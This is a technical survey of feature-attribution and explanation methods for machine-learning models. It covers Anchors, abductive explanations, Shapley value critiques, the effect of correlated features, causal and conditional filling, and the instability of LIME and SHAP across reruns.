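The search starts with an empty rule and adds one value at a time to the best candidates so far. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) compares this to beam search. With τ = 0.95, the search takes two steps to reach "not male, not an owner". With τ = 0.7, it stops after one step, at a rule that fails for a quarter of the completions.

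In practice, the search has to estimate each precision from random completions. *GANchors* (2019) describes this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses which of several uncertain options to sample next. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), looked for the shortest precise rule and used Hoeffding's inequality to decide when one candidate was better than the rest. For a single rule chosen in advance, by this inequality, 600 draws are enough to be 95% confident that the true precision is at most 0.05 below the observed share. A search that compares many candidates needs a stricter standard for each, because one of them may look precise by luck.

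In *A Sea of Words* (2022), Anchors explains a positive prediction for a restaurant review with four words. The rule has a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12, so about 3% of the sampled texts that contain all four words receive a different prediction. The paper also proves that Anchors gives sensible results for simple if-then classifiers, except that it can overlook a word that occurs too often in the text. For example, if the sampler drops each occurrence with probability 1/2, a word that occurs ten times is absent from only one in 1,024 samples, so the model is rarely tested without it.

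### Guarantees for every completion

An abductive explanation is the logical counterpart of a high-precision rule, but it allows no exceptions. It is a subset S of features such that fixing them at the instance's values guarantees the same prediction whatever values the other features take, and no feature can be dropped from S without losing that guarantee. A contrastive explanation is a minimal subset of features that can be changed to alter the prediction while all other features keep the instance's values. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, describe an abductive explanation as an answer to "Why?" and a contrastive explanation as an answer to "Why not?".

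Alice has one abductive explanation: her gender and the fact that she owns no property. Given these two features, the classifier rejects her whatever her employment and address. She also has two contrastive explanations, gender alone and ownership alone, because changing either one while holding her other features fixed would get her the loan. The first is evidence of bias, since a man with the same job and the same rented apartment would be approved.

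Liu and Lorini express both kinds of explanation in a logic that Grossi, Lorini and Schwarzentruber introduced in *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013) to study agents and games. Its central operator, [X]φ, means that φ is true for every possible input that agrees with the actual one on the features in X. For Alice, [gender, ownership] "rejected" is true, but [gender] "rejected" is false. When X contains only the few features to hold fixed, Liu and Lorini call the reading *selectis paribus*, "selected things equal". When X contains everything except the few features that change, the reading is the usual ceteris paribus. The set of possible inputs may exclude combinations that cannot occur, and the guarantee then does not cover them.

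The two kinds of explanation determine each other. If a subset S shares no feature with some contrastive explanation Y, then fixing S leaves every feature in Y free, and some change to those features alters the prediction. A sufficient subset must therefore contain at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, and the minimal subsets that do so are exactly the abductive explanations. Likewise, the contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal subsets that contain at least one feature from every abductive explanation. So a feature belongs to every abductive explanation, and is in that sense necessary, exactly when changing it alone can alter the prediction.

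These definitions also handle the case where the one-feature methods failed, the instance (0,0,1,0) under the rule that the output is 1 if A1 is 1 and A2 equals A3. The contrastive explanations are {A1, A2} and {A1, A3}, and the abductive explanations are {A1} and {A2, A3}. A4 appears in none of them, which separates it from the three features that matter. The abductive explanations also show two independent reasons for the output, which the Shapley values do not.

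A sufficient subset stays sufficient when a feature is added, but adding a feature to a rule can lower its precision. Adding Alice's job to the empty rule lowers precision from 0.625 to 0.25, because the classifier rejects everyone without a job and those completions no longer count.

### What 300 agreeing samples show

Suppose an analyst fixes a subset of features, draws 300 random completions and finds the same prediction for all of them. If a share p of all completions had a different prediction, all 300 draws would agree with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This probability drops to 5% when p is 0.0099. The analyst can therefore be 95% confident that less than about 1% of completions change the prediction.

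Twenty free yes/no features give 1,048,576 completions, so a failure rate of 0.99% means about 10,400 failures. Increasing the sample to 3,000 draws lowers the limit to 0.1%, which still allows about 1,050 failures. If only one completion fails, 300 draws have about a one in 3,500 chance of finding it. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the analyst would need to test 95% of the completions, or about 996,000, even without repeating any.

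Sampling can disprove a guarantee by finding one counterexample, but it can prove one only if the sample includes every completion and they all agree, which is usually impossible for numerical features. The failure rate also depends on how the sampler draws completions, since failures in combinations it rarely generates hardly lower the precision. Marques-Silva and Huang therefore note that rules from Anchors may or may not be logically sound.

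For some purposes, high precision is the more useful property. For example, a model might return 1 whenever x₁ is 1, unless 20 other yes/no features are all 1 as well. For an instance with x₁ = 1 and zeros elsewhere, fixing x₁ alone has a precision of 0.999999. An abductive explanation has to exclude the one exception, so it consists of x₁ and any one of the other features. There are 20 such explanations, and the second feature in each matters to someone who has to rule out a rare failure but is of little interest to someone who wants to know how the model usually behaves.

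### The cost of a proof

To prove a guarantee without testing every completion, software has to use the model's structure. In a decision tree, some completion changes the prediction exactly when the fixed values are compatible with every test on the path to a leaf with a different class, so checking each leaf once is enough to prove or refute the guarantee.

The usual way to find a minimal subset is to start with all features fixed and free them one at a time. If the prediction is still guaranteed to stay the same, the feature stays free; otherwise it is fixed again. For a tree with 20 features, this takes 20 passes through the leaves.

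In a forest, the vote depends on the combination of leaves that an input reaches, and 100 trees with 50 leaves each have up to 50¹⁰⁰ combinations. Neural networks have a similar problem with combinations of active units. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, and Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, report the following division between fast and hard cases, and *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) adds the results on neural additive models and on smallest subsets:

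| Model | Cost of an abductive explanation |
|---|---|
| Decision trees, naive Bayes, monotonic classifiers | One minimal subset in polynomial time |
| Neural additive models without interactions | A smallest subset, with a number of verifier calls proportional to the number of features |
| Random forests | Hard in general; software passes the problem to a logic or optimization solver |
| General neural networks | Hard in general; finding a smallest subset is Σ₂ᴾ-hard |

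Σ₂ᴾ is a class of problems that includes all of NP. Its problems have the form "is there a subset such that, for every completion, the prediction stays the same?", so even checking a proposed answer can be hard.

A minimal subset need not be a smallest one, as *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) illustrates. Suppose a model adds up the separate effects of four features, the instance scores 5, and the class changes if the score falls to 0. Letting each feature vary can lower the score by at most 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively. Freeing the first two lowers it by at most 3, but also freeing either of the others could change the class, so two features stay fixed. If the analyst frees the fourth feature first, freeing any other could change the class, so three stay fixed. Both fixed subsets are minimal, but only the first is smallest. In an additive model, the analyst can find a smallest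 subset by freeing features in order of how much each can lower the score, starting with the smallest amount. When features interact, how much one can lower the score depends on which others are free.

Because features interact, it also may not be safe to free several at once, even if each can be freed safely on its own. In "1 OR 1", the output stays at 1 when one input is free, but can change to 0 when both are. Boumazouza and colleagues avoid this error in FAME by calculating an upper bound on how much freeing a group of pixels could weaken the prediction. These bounds are quick to compute on a graphics processor. They can overestimate the effect but never underestimate it, so a group that passes is safe to free, but some harmless pixels fail the test and stay in the explanation. An exact verifier can remove them afterwards.

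They tested FAME on handwritten digits (MNIST) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), each with a fully connected and a convolutional network, and compared it with an earlier method, VeriX+. The averages, measured on a laptop-class processor, were:

| Network | Features fixed, VeriX+ | Time | Features fixed, FAME then VeriX+ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 14 s | 224 | 14 s |
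| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 57 s | 114 | 34 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 | 56 s | 333 | 9 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 | 185 s | 322 | 138 s |

Boumazouza and colleagues describe the explanations as consistently smaller, but they were larger for the fully connected sign network. The biggest model they handled was ResNet-2B, a residual network that sorts small colour photographs into ten categories. They believe theirs are the first formal explanations for such a complex architecture, and they consider methods that rely only on exact verifiers intractable for this network.

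The guarantees are also narrower than the one for Alice. Each free pixel may change by at most 0.05 for the digits and 0.01 for the signs, so the proofs do not cover arbitrary values of the free pixels. The explanation of why the network classified a digit as a 7 is also long, since it fixes 114 of the image's 784 pixels.

Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, save verification time by checking for only one dangerous mistake, such as reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit. Their method ranks the pixels by their influence on that mistake, then looks for the longest list of top-ranked pixels that can all vary slightly without causing it while the other pixels stay fixed. If a list is safe, so is every shorter one, so a binary search finds the limit with about log₂(n) verifier calls instead of n. The tests again used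 small images, including digits, letters and traffic signs.

Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, caution against assuming that a problem that is hard in general is hard in every case. Better algorithms and hardware have made solvers for mixed-integer optimization, one of the tools for such proofs, between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. Vidal and Ferry still consider scalability an important challenge.

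### Shapley values for features that no explanation needs

Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. Abductive and contrastive explanations are dual, so an irrelevant feature appears in no contrastive explanation either. They argue that Shapley values mislead users because these values can give weight to irrelevant features and none to relevant ones.

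Létoffé and colleagues demonstrate this with a function of two yes/no features. The output is 1 if x₁ is 1. If x₁ is 0, the output is −1/2 when x₂ is 0 and 3/2 when x₂ is 1. For the instance (1,1), fixing x₁ guarantees the output of 1, and changing x₂ alone does nothing. The only abductive explanation is therefore {x₁}. With all four inputs as reference rows, the value function is:

| S | Outputs of the completions | v(S) | Does S guarantee the output? |
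|---|---|---|---|
| empty | −1/2, 3/2, 1, 1 | 3/4 | no |
| x₁ | 1, 1 | 1 | yes |
| x₂ | 3/2, 1 | 5/4 | no |
| both | 1 | 1 | yes |

The marginal contribution of x₁ is 1/4 when S is empty and −1/4 when S contains x₂, so its Shapley value is 0. For x₂, the contributions are 1/2 and 0, which average to 1/4. The whole difference from the average is therefore attributed to x₂, which is irrelevant, even though x₁ decides the output. These values are exact, so sampling error does not explain the result. Létoffé and colleagues also construct continuous functions of real-valued features with the same problem.

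To find out how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang went through all 65,534 non-constant Boolean functions of four variables, with 16 instances each:

| Problem | Functions with at least one such instance | Share of all instances |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero value | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature has a value of 0 | 11.9% | 4.1% |
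| An irrelevant feature has the largest value of all | 1.9% | 0.2% |

Ranks here are based on absolute values. The paper emphasizes the percentages of functions, but the lower percentages in the last column are more relevant to a user explaining one prediction. The count also gives every Boolean function equal weight, although trained models are not a random sample of them.

One of the rare cases in the last row is a function that returns 1 if x₁ is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. For the instance (0,0,0,0), the output is 0, and the only abductive explanation is {x₂, x₃, x₄}. Yet x₁ has the largest Shapley value, 0.172, compared with −0.120 for each of the others. Its value is positive because the output can be 1 only if x₁ is 0, so knowing that x₁ is 0 raises the expected output. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence of the Shapley value because x₁ plays no role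 in setting the prediction to 0 or in changing it.

In Alice's case, if all combinations of feature values are equally common, the Shapley values are −7/24 each for gender and ownership, 5/24 for employment and 0 for address. Employment is irrelevant, because the classifier would also reject her without a job. But having a job raises the chance of acceptance for an applicant whose gender or ownership is unknown, so its Shapley value is positive. Alice could use the Shapley values to learn which of her feature values counted in her favour, but she would be misled if she took the 5/24 as a reason for her rejection.

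Marques-Silva and Huang quote a claim by Štrumbelj and Kononenko that a feature with no influence on the prediction receives a Shapley value of 0. The dummy axiom guarantees this only for a feature that adds nothing to any subset. An irrelevant feature may add something to subsets that leave other features free, as employment does. The examples therefore refute a loose reading of the axiom, not the axiom itself. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers several other objections. For instance, replacing minimal subsets with the smallest ones would not fix the problem with the Shapley values, since most of the examples have only one explanation.

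In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang concluded that the whole concept of Shapley values for explainability was flawed. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), from the same group, instead attributes the fault to the value function. It keeps the Shapley formula but sets v(S) to 1 when S guarantees the prediction and to 0 when it does not. Every irrelevant feature then receives 0, and every relevant one receives a positive value. In the two-feature example, x₁ receives 1 and x₂ receives 0. Alice's gender and ownership receive 1/2 each, and her employment receives 0. The new values have no sign and do not reflect how much the output moves. They are also not independent evidence against the old values, because the new value function defines importance as relevance.

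Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from the SHAP software with those from their own program, using a similarity score from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top few features. The average score was 0.84 for a decision tree on iris flowers, between 0.05 and 0.43 for boosted trees, and 0 for an image network. Their conclusion that the rankings are essentially uncorrelated fits the image network but not the decision tree.

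In these experiments, their program estimates the new values with the ordering-based sampling from the earlier sections. It counts a subset as sufficient if no row in a recorded sample contradicts it. Passing this test does not prove that the subset is sufficient, because a completion outside the sample could still change the prediction.

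## When the fixed and changed values could not occur together, from 2019

An abductive explanation must hold for every completion, including those that could never describe a real case. Shapley values also average over such inputs, and even a strict comparison can pair a changed value with fixed values that make it impossible. Statisticians had noticed since at least 2007 that importance scores behave oddly when features are correlated. From 2019, researchers traced the problem to these unrealistic inputs and began to disagree about which hybrid inputs an explanation should use.

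### A tiny flat with six rooms

Suppose a model predicts the price of a flat from its floor area and number of rooms, and an analyst wants to explain its prediction for a 25 m² studio. To find out how much the number of rooms matters, the analyst keeps the area at 25 m² and changes the number of rooms from one to six. Each room would then have about 4 m². The training data contain no such flat, so training hardly constrains the price the model predicts for it.

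In an extreme case, every flat in the data has exactly 25 m² per room. Two very different models then fit the data equally well:

| Flat | Model A: €4,000 per m² | Model B: €100,000 per room |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m², one room | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| 150 m², six rooms | €600,000 | €600,000 |
| 25 m², six rooms | €100,000 | €600,000 |

The two models make the same predictions for flats like those in the data. But changing the studio's number of rooms to six leaves model A's prediction unchanged and raises model B's by €500,000. Both comparisons describe their model correctly, but the difference between them comes from the learning algorithm rather than the data.

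*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a medical model that includes both gender and pregnancy. If an analyst assigns pregnancy at random, the model has to make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions other impossible inputs, such as retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. A model's behaviour on such inputs can make an explanation of real inputs misleading.

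### A forest's predictions where it has no data

Hooker and Mentch measured this effect on permutation importance, a global score computed by shuffling one feature's values among the rows and recording how much the model's error grows. They did not test Shapley values, but a shuffled row is also a hybrid input, with one value from another row and the rest from its own.

In Hooker and Mentch's simplest test, the outcome is x₁ plus a little noise, and x₂ has no effect. Both features lie between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.9, so nearly all data points are close to the diagonal of a square. They trained a random forest on 200 points and repeated the test 100 times. Near the diagonal, the forest's output depended almost only on x₁. In the two empty corners, it also changed with x₂. The shuffled points filled the whole square, so many of them landed in those corners and made x₂ look important.

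The errors arise because each tree divides the square into rectangles and returns the average outcome of the training points in each one. The correct output is high in the corner where x₁ is high and x₂ is low. But a rectangle that reaches into this corner must also contain some training points, and these are on the diagonal. A tall rectangle extends up to points with a high x₁ and returns a high value, while a wide one extends across to points with a low x₁ and returns a low value. The forest averages these values, so its prediction is too low.

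Hooker and Mentch also ran a test with ten features and 2,000 observations, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. Five features had a weight of 1, and two of these had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. In forests and neural networks, the correlated pair ranked above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. When all features were independent, the rankings were correct for both types of model.

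Linear regression gave the correct ranking in both cases. A linear model extends the same straight line into regions without data, which was correct here because the true relationship was linear. Hooker and Mentch conclude that the scores mislead only when a flexible model is trained on correlated features, a combination they consider very common. The ceteris-paribus curves of their neural networks also differed greatly from the true relationship when the features were correlated.

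### Two ways to fill in the other features

The examples so far all use independent filling, which takes the values of the features outside S from reference rows, regardless of the values in S. Conditional filling draws them from their distribution given the values in S, so a 25 m² flat would get only numbers of rooms that occur in flats of that size.

The model f = x₁, which ignores x₂, shows how much the choice matters. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The model's output is 1 for the explained instance, (1, 1), and 0 on average.

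| Filling | v(empty set) | v(x₁) | v(x₂) | v(both) | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The two methods differ only in v(x₂), for which x₂ stays at 1 and the analyst fills in x₁. With independent filling, x₁ averages 0, as in the whole population. With conditional filling, it averages 0.8, because rows with x₂ = 1 tend to have a high x₁. Under conditional filling, the attribution of x₁ is therefore the average of 1 − 0 and 1 − 0.8, which is 0.6, and that of x₂ is the average of 0.8 − 0 and 1 − 1, which is 0.4.

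Independent filling produces many unusual inputs here. About 95% of real rows with x₂ = 1 have an x₁ between −0.4 and 2, but 37% of the hybrids from independent filling are outside that range. This is harmless in the example because f = x₁ is correct everywhere, but a forest trained on such data could return almost anything for some of these hybrids.

Conditional filling can also give nonzero attributions when there is no difference from the average output to explain. For the instance (0, 1), the output and the average output are both 0. Independent filling gives each feature an attribution of 0, while conditional filling gives −0.4 to x₁ and 0.4 to x₂.

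### Describing the function or respecting the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for independent filling. In their example, f is again x₁, and the two features are always equal, either both 0 or both 1. For the instance (1, 1), conditional filling attributes 1/4 to each feature, although only x₁ affects the output. The dummy axiom does not rule this out, because learning that x₂ is 1 raises the conditional v from 1/2 to 1.

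Janzing and colleagues argue that changing one input to the model does not change the others, however the real features influence each other, so the other inputs should keep their usual joint distribution. They therefore consider Lundberg and Lee's conditional definition of SHAP values wrong and the independent approximation right, and they warn other researchers against "improving" the software with better conditional estimates.

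*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, one of the papers they had in mind, extends Kernel SHAP to conditional filling. According to this paper, assuming independence can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model. The paper reports more accurate approximations to the true Shapley values, but "true" here means the values under conditional filling. The attributions of 1 and 0 for f = x₁ are each wrong by 0.4 by that standard, though they are exactly right by the standard of Janzing and colleagues.

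The two models of flat prices show what each side gains and loses. Suppose the average prediction is €250,000, so the studio's prediction is €150,000 below average:

| Filling | Model A: area | Model A: rooms | Model B: area | Model B: rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | −€150,000 | 0 | 0 | −€150,000 |
| Conditional | −€75,000 | −€75,000 | −€75,000 | −€75,000 |

Independent filling shows which feature each formula uses, which an auditor may need to know if, for example, using one of the features is illegal. However, it requires running the models on flats that do not exist. Conditional filling uses only real combinations, so two models that agree on all of them always receive the same attributions. Those attributions show how informative each feature is about the prediction, but not which of the two features the model uses.

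Conditional filling also creates an estimation problem. Sarpong and Commey note that it requires averages conditional on many features at once, and the analyst has to estimate these from limited data. Every subset S needs its own conditional distribution, and few or no rows may match the instance on all features in a large subset. The attributions then contain errors from the estimated distributions as well as sampling error.

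Realistic replacements can also push the output in one direction. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) examines a language model that classified the film review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. One comparison used to measure the effect of "plot" keeps "is fun but" and fills in the other words with plausible ones. The model gave "plot is fun but brief" a 0.03 probability of being negative, and "practice is fun but brief" a probability of 0.51. Because the replacement "practice" raises the probability, restoring "plot" appears to lower it by 0.48.

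Lu found that both kinds of filling usually picked out "confusing" and "fun" as the most influential words, but often misplaced "plot" and "but". The reference ranking came from a quantitative test of several rankings that language researchers had proposed, so it was not independently known to be correct. Lu recommends replacement words that reveal nothing about the predicted class.

### When a change has consequences

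In the real world, changing one feature usually changes others as well. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, illustrates this with a bank that grants a loan if

$$\text{income}+5\times\text{savings}-225{,}000>0$$

The applicant's savings equal 30% of income plus an initial deposit. With an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000, the savings are 40,000, the score is 25,000, and the bank grants the loan.

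If the applicant's income rises by 10,000 and savings stay fixed, the score rises by 10,000. But savings depend on income, so they would rise by 3,000 and add another 15,000 to the score. The full effect is 25,000, two and a half times the ceteris-paribus result. The ceteris-paribus result correctly describes the bank's formula, but the full effect is more useful to an applicant considering a better-paid job.

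Conditional filling does not solve this problem, because correlation has no direction. Applicants with high savings also have higher incomes on average, so conditional filling would raise a person's income when their savings increase, even though savings do not affect income in the example. Causal filling would update the features that the changed feature affects and leave its causes as they were.

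For f = x₁ with a correlation of 0.8, the results of causal filling depend on the causal structure. If x₁ causes x₂, or if a third factor causes both, setting x₂ to 1 does not change x₁, and the attributions are 1 and 0. If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 raises the average of x₁ to 0.8, and the attributions are 0.6 and 0.4. The data look the same in all these cases, so the analyst needs to know the causal structure. Lu set causal filling aside because analysts rarely do. Confusingly, papers use "interventional" both for causal filling, which models a change in the world, and for independent filling, which changes only the program's inputs.

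Beckers also objects to how explanations describe the features that they leave unchanged. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 are enough for the loan. This is true only if the applicant's savings stay the same, but the bank does not say so. The applicant concludes that the savings do not matter and spends 20,000 of them. The score falls to −75,000, and the bank refuses the loan.

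Beckers therefore requires an explanation to name the variables it assumes are shielded from outside changes. Shielding a variable is different from holding it fixed. If savings are shielded and income rises by 10,000, savings still grow by 3,000 as a result. To hold them fixed at 40,000, the applicant would have to spend the extra 3,000, which is itself an intervention. An explanation based on savings of 45,001 does not need to shield any other feature, because that amount guarantees the loan whatever happens to the others.

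The example also shows the risk of using Anchors for advice. Everyone with savings above 1,000,000 rents a safety deposit box at the bank, and nobody else does. Among real applicants, "has a safety deposit box" therefore predicts a loan with perfect precision, but renting a box would not help anyone get a loan. Beckers accepts feature attributions as explanations of the model itself and objects only to using them as advice. The paper's definitions assume a complete and deterministic causal model, which Beckers acknowledges is hard to obtain.

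### Replacing one feature with plausible values

Wang, Katta and colleagues (2026), in *LUCID*, published in October 2026, combine strict comparisons with conditional filling. Their method changes only one feature and keeps all the others at the instance's values, as ceteris-paribus profiles do, but draws the new values u from the feature's distribution given the others. The score is the average squared change in the output, which splits into two parts:

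$$\mathrm{LUCID}_j(x)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big[f(u,x_{-j})\big]}_{\text{dispersion}}+\underbrace{\big(f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(u,x_{-j})]\big)^2}_{\text{displacement}}$$

Dispersion measures how much the output varies over plausible values of the feature. Displacement measures how far the actual output is from the average of those outputs. It is the square of the 2008 difference, except that the average includes only values that fit the rest of the instance.

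For f = x₁ at (1, 1), the plausible values of x₁ have a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.36, so the score of x₁ is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40. It would be 2 if the new values came from the whole population. The score of x₂ is 0 because the model does not use it. LUCID avoids both the unusual inputs of independent filling and the credit that conditional Shapley values give to an unused feature. It also needs only one conditional distribution per feature instead of one per subset.

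A score of 0 can still mean that the model ignores the feature, that all plausible values lead to the same output, or that the other features determine the value completely. In the flat data, the area and the number of rooms determine each other, so both features score 0 in both models. For f = x₁, the average score of x₁ is 2(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. This average falls towards 0 as ρ approaches 1, even though x₁ is the only feature the model uses.

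Wang and colleagues deal with this by also scoring groups of features that change together. They trained a model on 8,645 hourly records of bicycle rentals. During the day, and especially in the evening rush hour, the joint score for temperature, humidity and season was much higher than the sum of their separate scores. Temperature and season accounted for most of the difference, because each limits the plausible values of the other.

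The conditional distributions have to be estimated from the data. Borgonovo and colleagues transform each feature to follow a normal distribution, predict it from the other features, shuffle the prediction errors among the rows and convert the results back to the original scale. In a test with two features and a correlation of 0.95, the new points stayed within the cloud of real data, whereas plain shuffling scattered points far outside it. The method is exact if the dependence between the features has the form known as a Gaussian copula.

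Shuffling the errors assumes that they are equally large everywhere. Wang and colleagues, who include two of that method's designers, give an example where this assumption fails. In it, f = x₁, and x₁ has mean 0 and standard deviation |x₂|. For the instance (0, 0.1), the exact LUCID score is 0.01, but shuffled errors would give 1. The mistakes cancel out over the data set, so they would not show up in a global score.

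Wang and colleagues instead estimate the whole conditional distribution with DR-BART, a method based on many small regression trees. They compared the estimated scores for x₁ with exact LUCID scores on five simulated data sets. Three of the methods had these mean squared errors:

| Simulated data | LUCID with DR-BART | Borgonovo and colleagues' method | CLIQUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent features, effect of x₁ switched on or off by x₃ | 0.022 | 0.543 | 0.001 |
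| Correlated normal features, f = x₁ | 0.004 | 0.011 | 4.460 |
| Spread of x₁ depends on x₂ | 0.449 | 2.485 | 2.060 |
| Interacting features | 0.401 | 4.315 | 83.673 |
| Extreme values | 0.066 | 0.851 | 0.251 |

CLIQUE, which draws its new values from the whole population, was the most accurate when the features were independent. Its large errors elsewhere were measured against LUCID's definition of importance, so they do not show that CLIQUE calculates its own score badly. Comparing LUCID with Borgonovo and colleagues' method is more informative, since both aim for plausible replacements.

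DR-BART also gives an uncertainty interval for each score. With the correlated normal features, the 90% intervals contained the exact score in 91.7% of cases. The intervals account for errors in the estimated distribution, but not for disagreement about whether a highly predictable feature should count as unimportant.

### Attribution without new inputs

*Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (Li and Ting, November 2025) goes further and excludes hybrid inputs altogether. Under its definition, an attribution is valid only if it comes from an unmodified data set with the same distribution as the classifier's training data. LIME and the usual SHAP software do not meet this definition. Li and Ting accept that such methods describe a model over its whole input space, but see little practical use for such a description.

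Their own method, DFAX, makes no ceteris-paribus comparisons. It runs the classifier once on every row of the data and sorts the rows by predicted class. For each feature, it takes values near the instance's own, estimates how common they are among rows with the same prediction, and subtracts how common they are among all other rows. A value that is common in the predicted class and rare elsewhere gets a high score.

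Li and Ting tested DFAX on ten tabular, text and image data sets, explaining 100 instances from each. They replaced the highest-ranked features first and measured how quickly the probability of the predicted class fell. A faster fall gives a lower deletion score, which is better. They then restored the features in the same order and measured how quickly the probability recovered. A faster recovery gives a higher insertion score, which is better.

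| Method | Average deletion score | Average insertion score |
|---|---|---|
| DFAX | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| DLIME (a version of LIME that uses real rows) | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| SHAP | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Random ranking | 0.57 | 0.58 |

In another test on breast-tumour data, they kept the values of each cell's 157 highest-ranked genes, out of 314, and replaced the rest. The classifier's prediction stayed the same for 96% of the cells when DFAX ranked the genes and for 80% when DLIME did.

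In all these tests, Li and Ting replaced features with random values, which creates synthetic inputs of the kind their definition excludes. They reply that the restriction applies to building an explanation, not to evaluating it. But if a classifier's behaviour on such inputs is irrelevant, as they argue, good scores on those inputs are weak evidence that an explanation is right about real ones.

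DFAX also gives credit to features that the model does not use. Suppose a classifier returns class 1 whenever x₁ is above 0, and x₁ and x₂ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8. For the instance (1, 1), with exact densities, DFAX gives x₁ a score of 0.48 and the unused x₂ 0.40. Because DFAX examines one feature at a time, it can also miss joint effects. If the class is 1 when exactly one of two binary features is 1, and all four combinations are equally common, each feature value occurs equally often in both classes, so both features score 0.

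### Wavelengths that change together

Sometimes scientists know enough about their data to design realistic changes directly. *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes*, first released in January 2026, deals with the spectra of planets outside the solar system. A spectrum records how much starlight the planet blocks in each of many narrow wavelength bins. Software uses these values to estimate how much water, carbon dioxide and other gases the atmosphere contains.

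Neighbouring bins cannot vary separately. Carbon dioxide absorbs light at 4.3 micrometres but also at 4.2 and 4.4, so an atmosphere with a very high value in the middle bin would have high values on both sides. Raising one bin alone produces a spectrum that no atmosphere could have. The proposed method raises or lowers neighbouring bins together in a smooth bump, with the largest change in the middle. The bump is 0.1 micrometres wide at half its height, which matches how quickly the correlation between bins falls with distance in simulated spectra.

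The researchers compared the two kinds of change on the planet HD 209458 b, whose spectrum has 18 bins. They changed the spectrum around each bin by six different amounts and repeated the whole analysis each time, which took 108 runs for each kind of change. They used established software that fits a physical model to the spectrum, rather than a neural network, so that poor training could not be the cause of strange results.

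| Result | Single bin | Smooth bump |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the change that the best-fitting physical model reproduced | 33% | 76% |
| Average correlation between importance maps from different sizes of change | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Typical shift in a gas estimate, as a multiple of the software's sampling error | 2.6 | 7.3 |

The physical model could not produce most of a single-bin change, so the software treated it largely as noise. In 16 of the 18 bins, the water estimate changed direction at least twice as the single-bin change grew. With the smooth bump, it changed direction at most once in 11 of the 18 bins.

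For water, the importance of each bin under the smooth change had a correlation of 0.82 with a reference calculated from the physical model. In both, the important bins were in the gap between two water bands, at 1.27 to 1.32 micrometres, not at the centre of the 1.4-micrometre band, where water absorbs most. At the centre of the band, a change in cloud height can compensate for a change in water, so the gap determines the estimate. The researchers do not treat the reference as the only correct answer because it is based on correlations among the atmospheres that fit the observation.

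The more realistic change gives less detail, because the result applies to a stretch of the spectrum instead of a single bin. A wider bump would blur the result further, and a narrower one would produce more impossible spectra. Even at the chosen width, some changes are unrealistic. Sulphur dioxide absorbs at both 3.65 and 4.04 micrometres, so a real change in that gas would affect both places, while the bump changes only one.

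## Which importance rankings survive the sampling error, from 2021

Even when the method for filling in the features outside S is fixed, rerunning the software usually gives slightly different attributions because the random draws differ. Many users read an explanation as a ranked list, so a small change can swap two features with similar values and alter what users conclude.

### Reruns on the same instance

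*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* gives an example from the German Credit data, a set of loan applicant records. A neural network rejected an applicant with high confidence. In one SHAP run, the top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan length. In another run with the same network and applicant, the top three were savings, checking account and credit history.

Researchers had noticed the problem earlier with LIME, which draws new on/off patterns in every run. *OptiLIME* (2020) identifies this sampling as the main source of the instability. According to *Green LIME* (2025), a feature can raise the prediction in one run and lower it in the next. In *S-LIME* (2021), Zhou, Hooker and Wang used LIME to explain one prediction of a random forest on breast-cancer data 100 times, with 1,000 new samples each time. LIME selected five features per run, but only three appeared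 consistently, and their order varied.

LIME's selection step adds to the variation. The lasso adds features one at a time, choosing the one most strongly correlated with what the earlier features leave unexplained. If two candidates have similar correlations, which one enters first depends on chance, and that choice affects all later ones.

*BayLIME* (2020) measured the agreement between repeated rankings with Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings. Other researchers replaced the random samples with training rows, which makes the result repeatable, but *OptiLIME* warns that the approximation can be poor where there are few such rows. Zhou and colleagues kept the random sampling and tested whether the sample was large enough. At each selection step, their method estimates how likely a new sample is to put the two strongest candidates in the same order. If the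 probability is too low, the method calculates a larger sample size and starts again. Two equally important features might never pass this test, so the user can set a maximum sample size.

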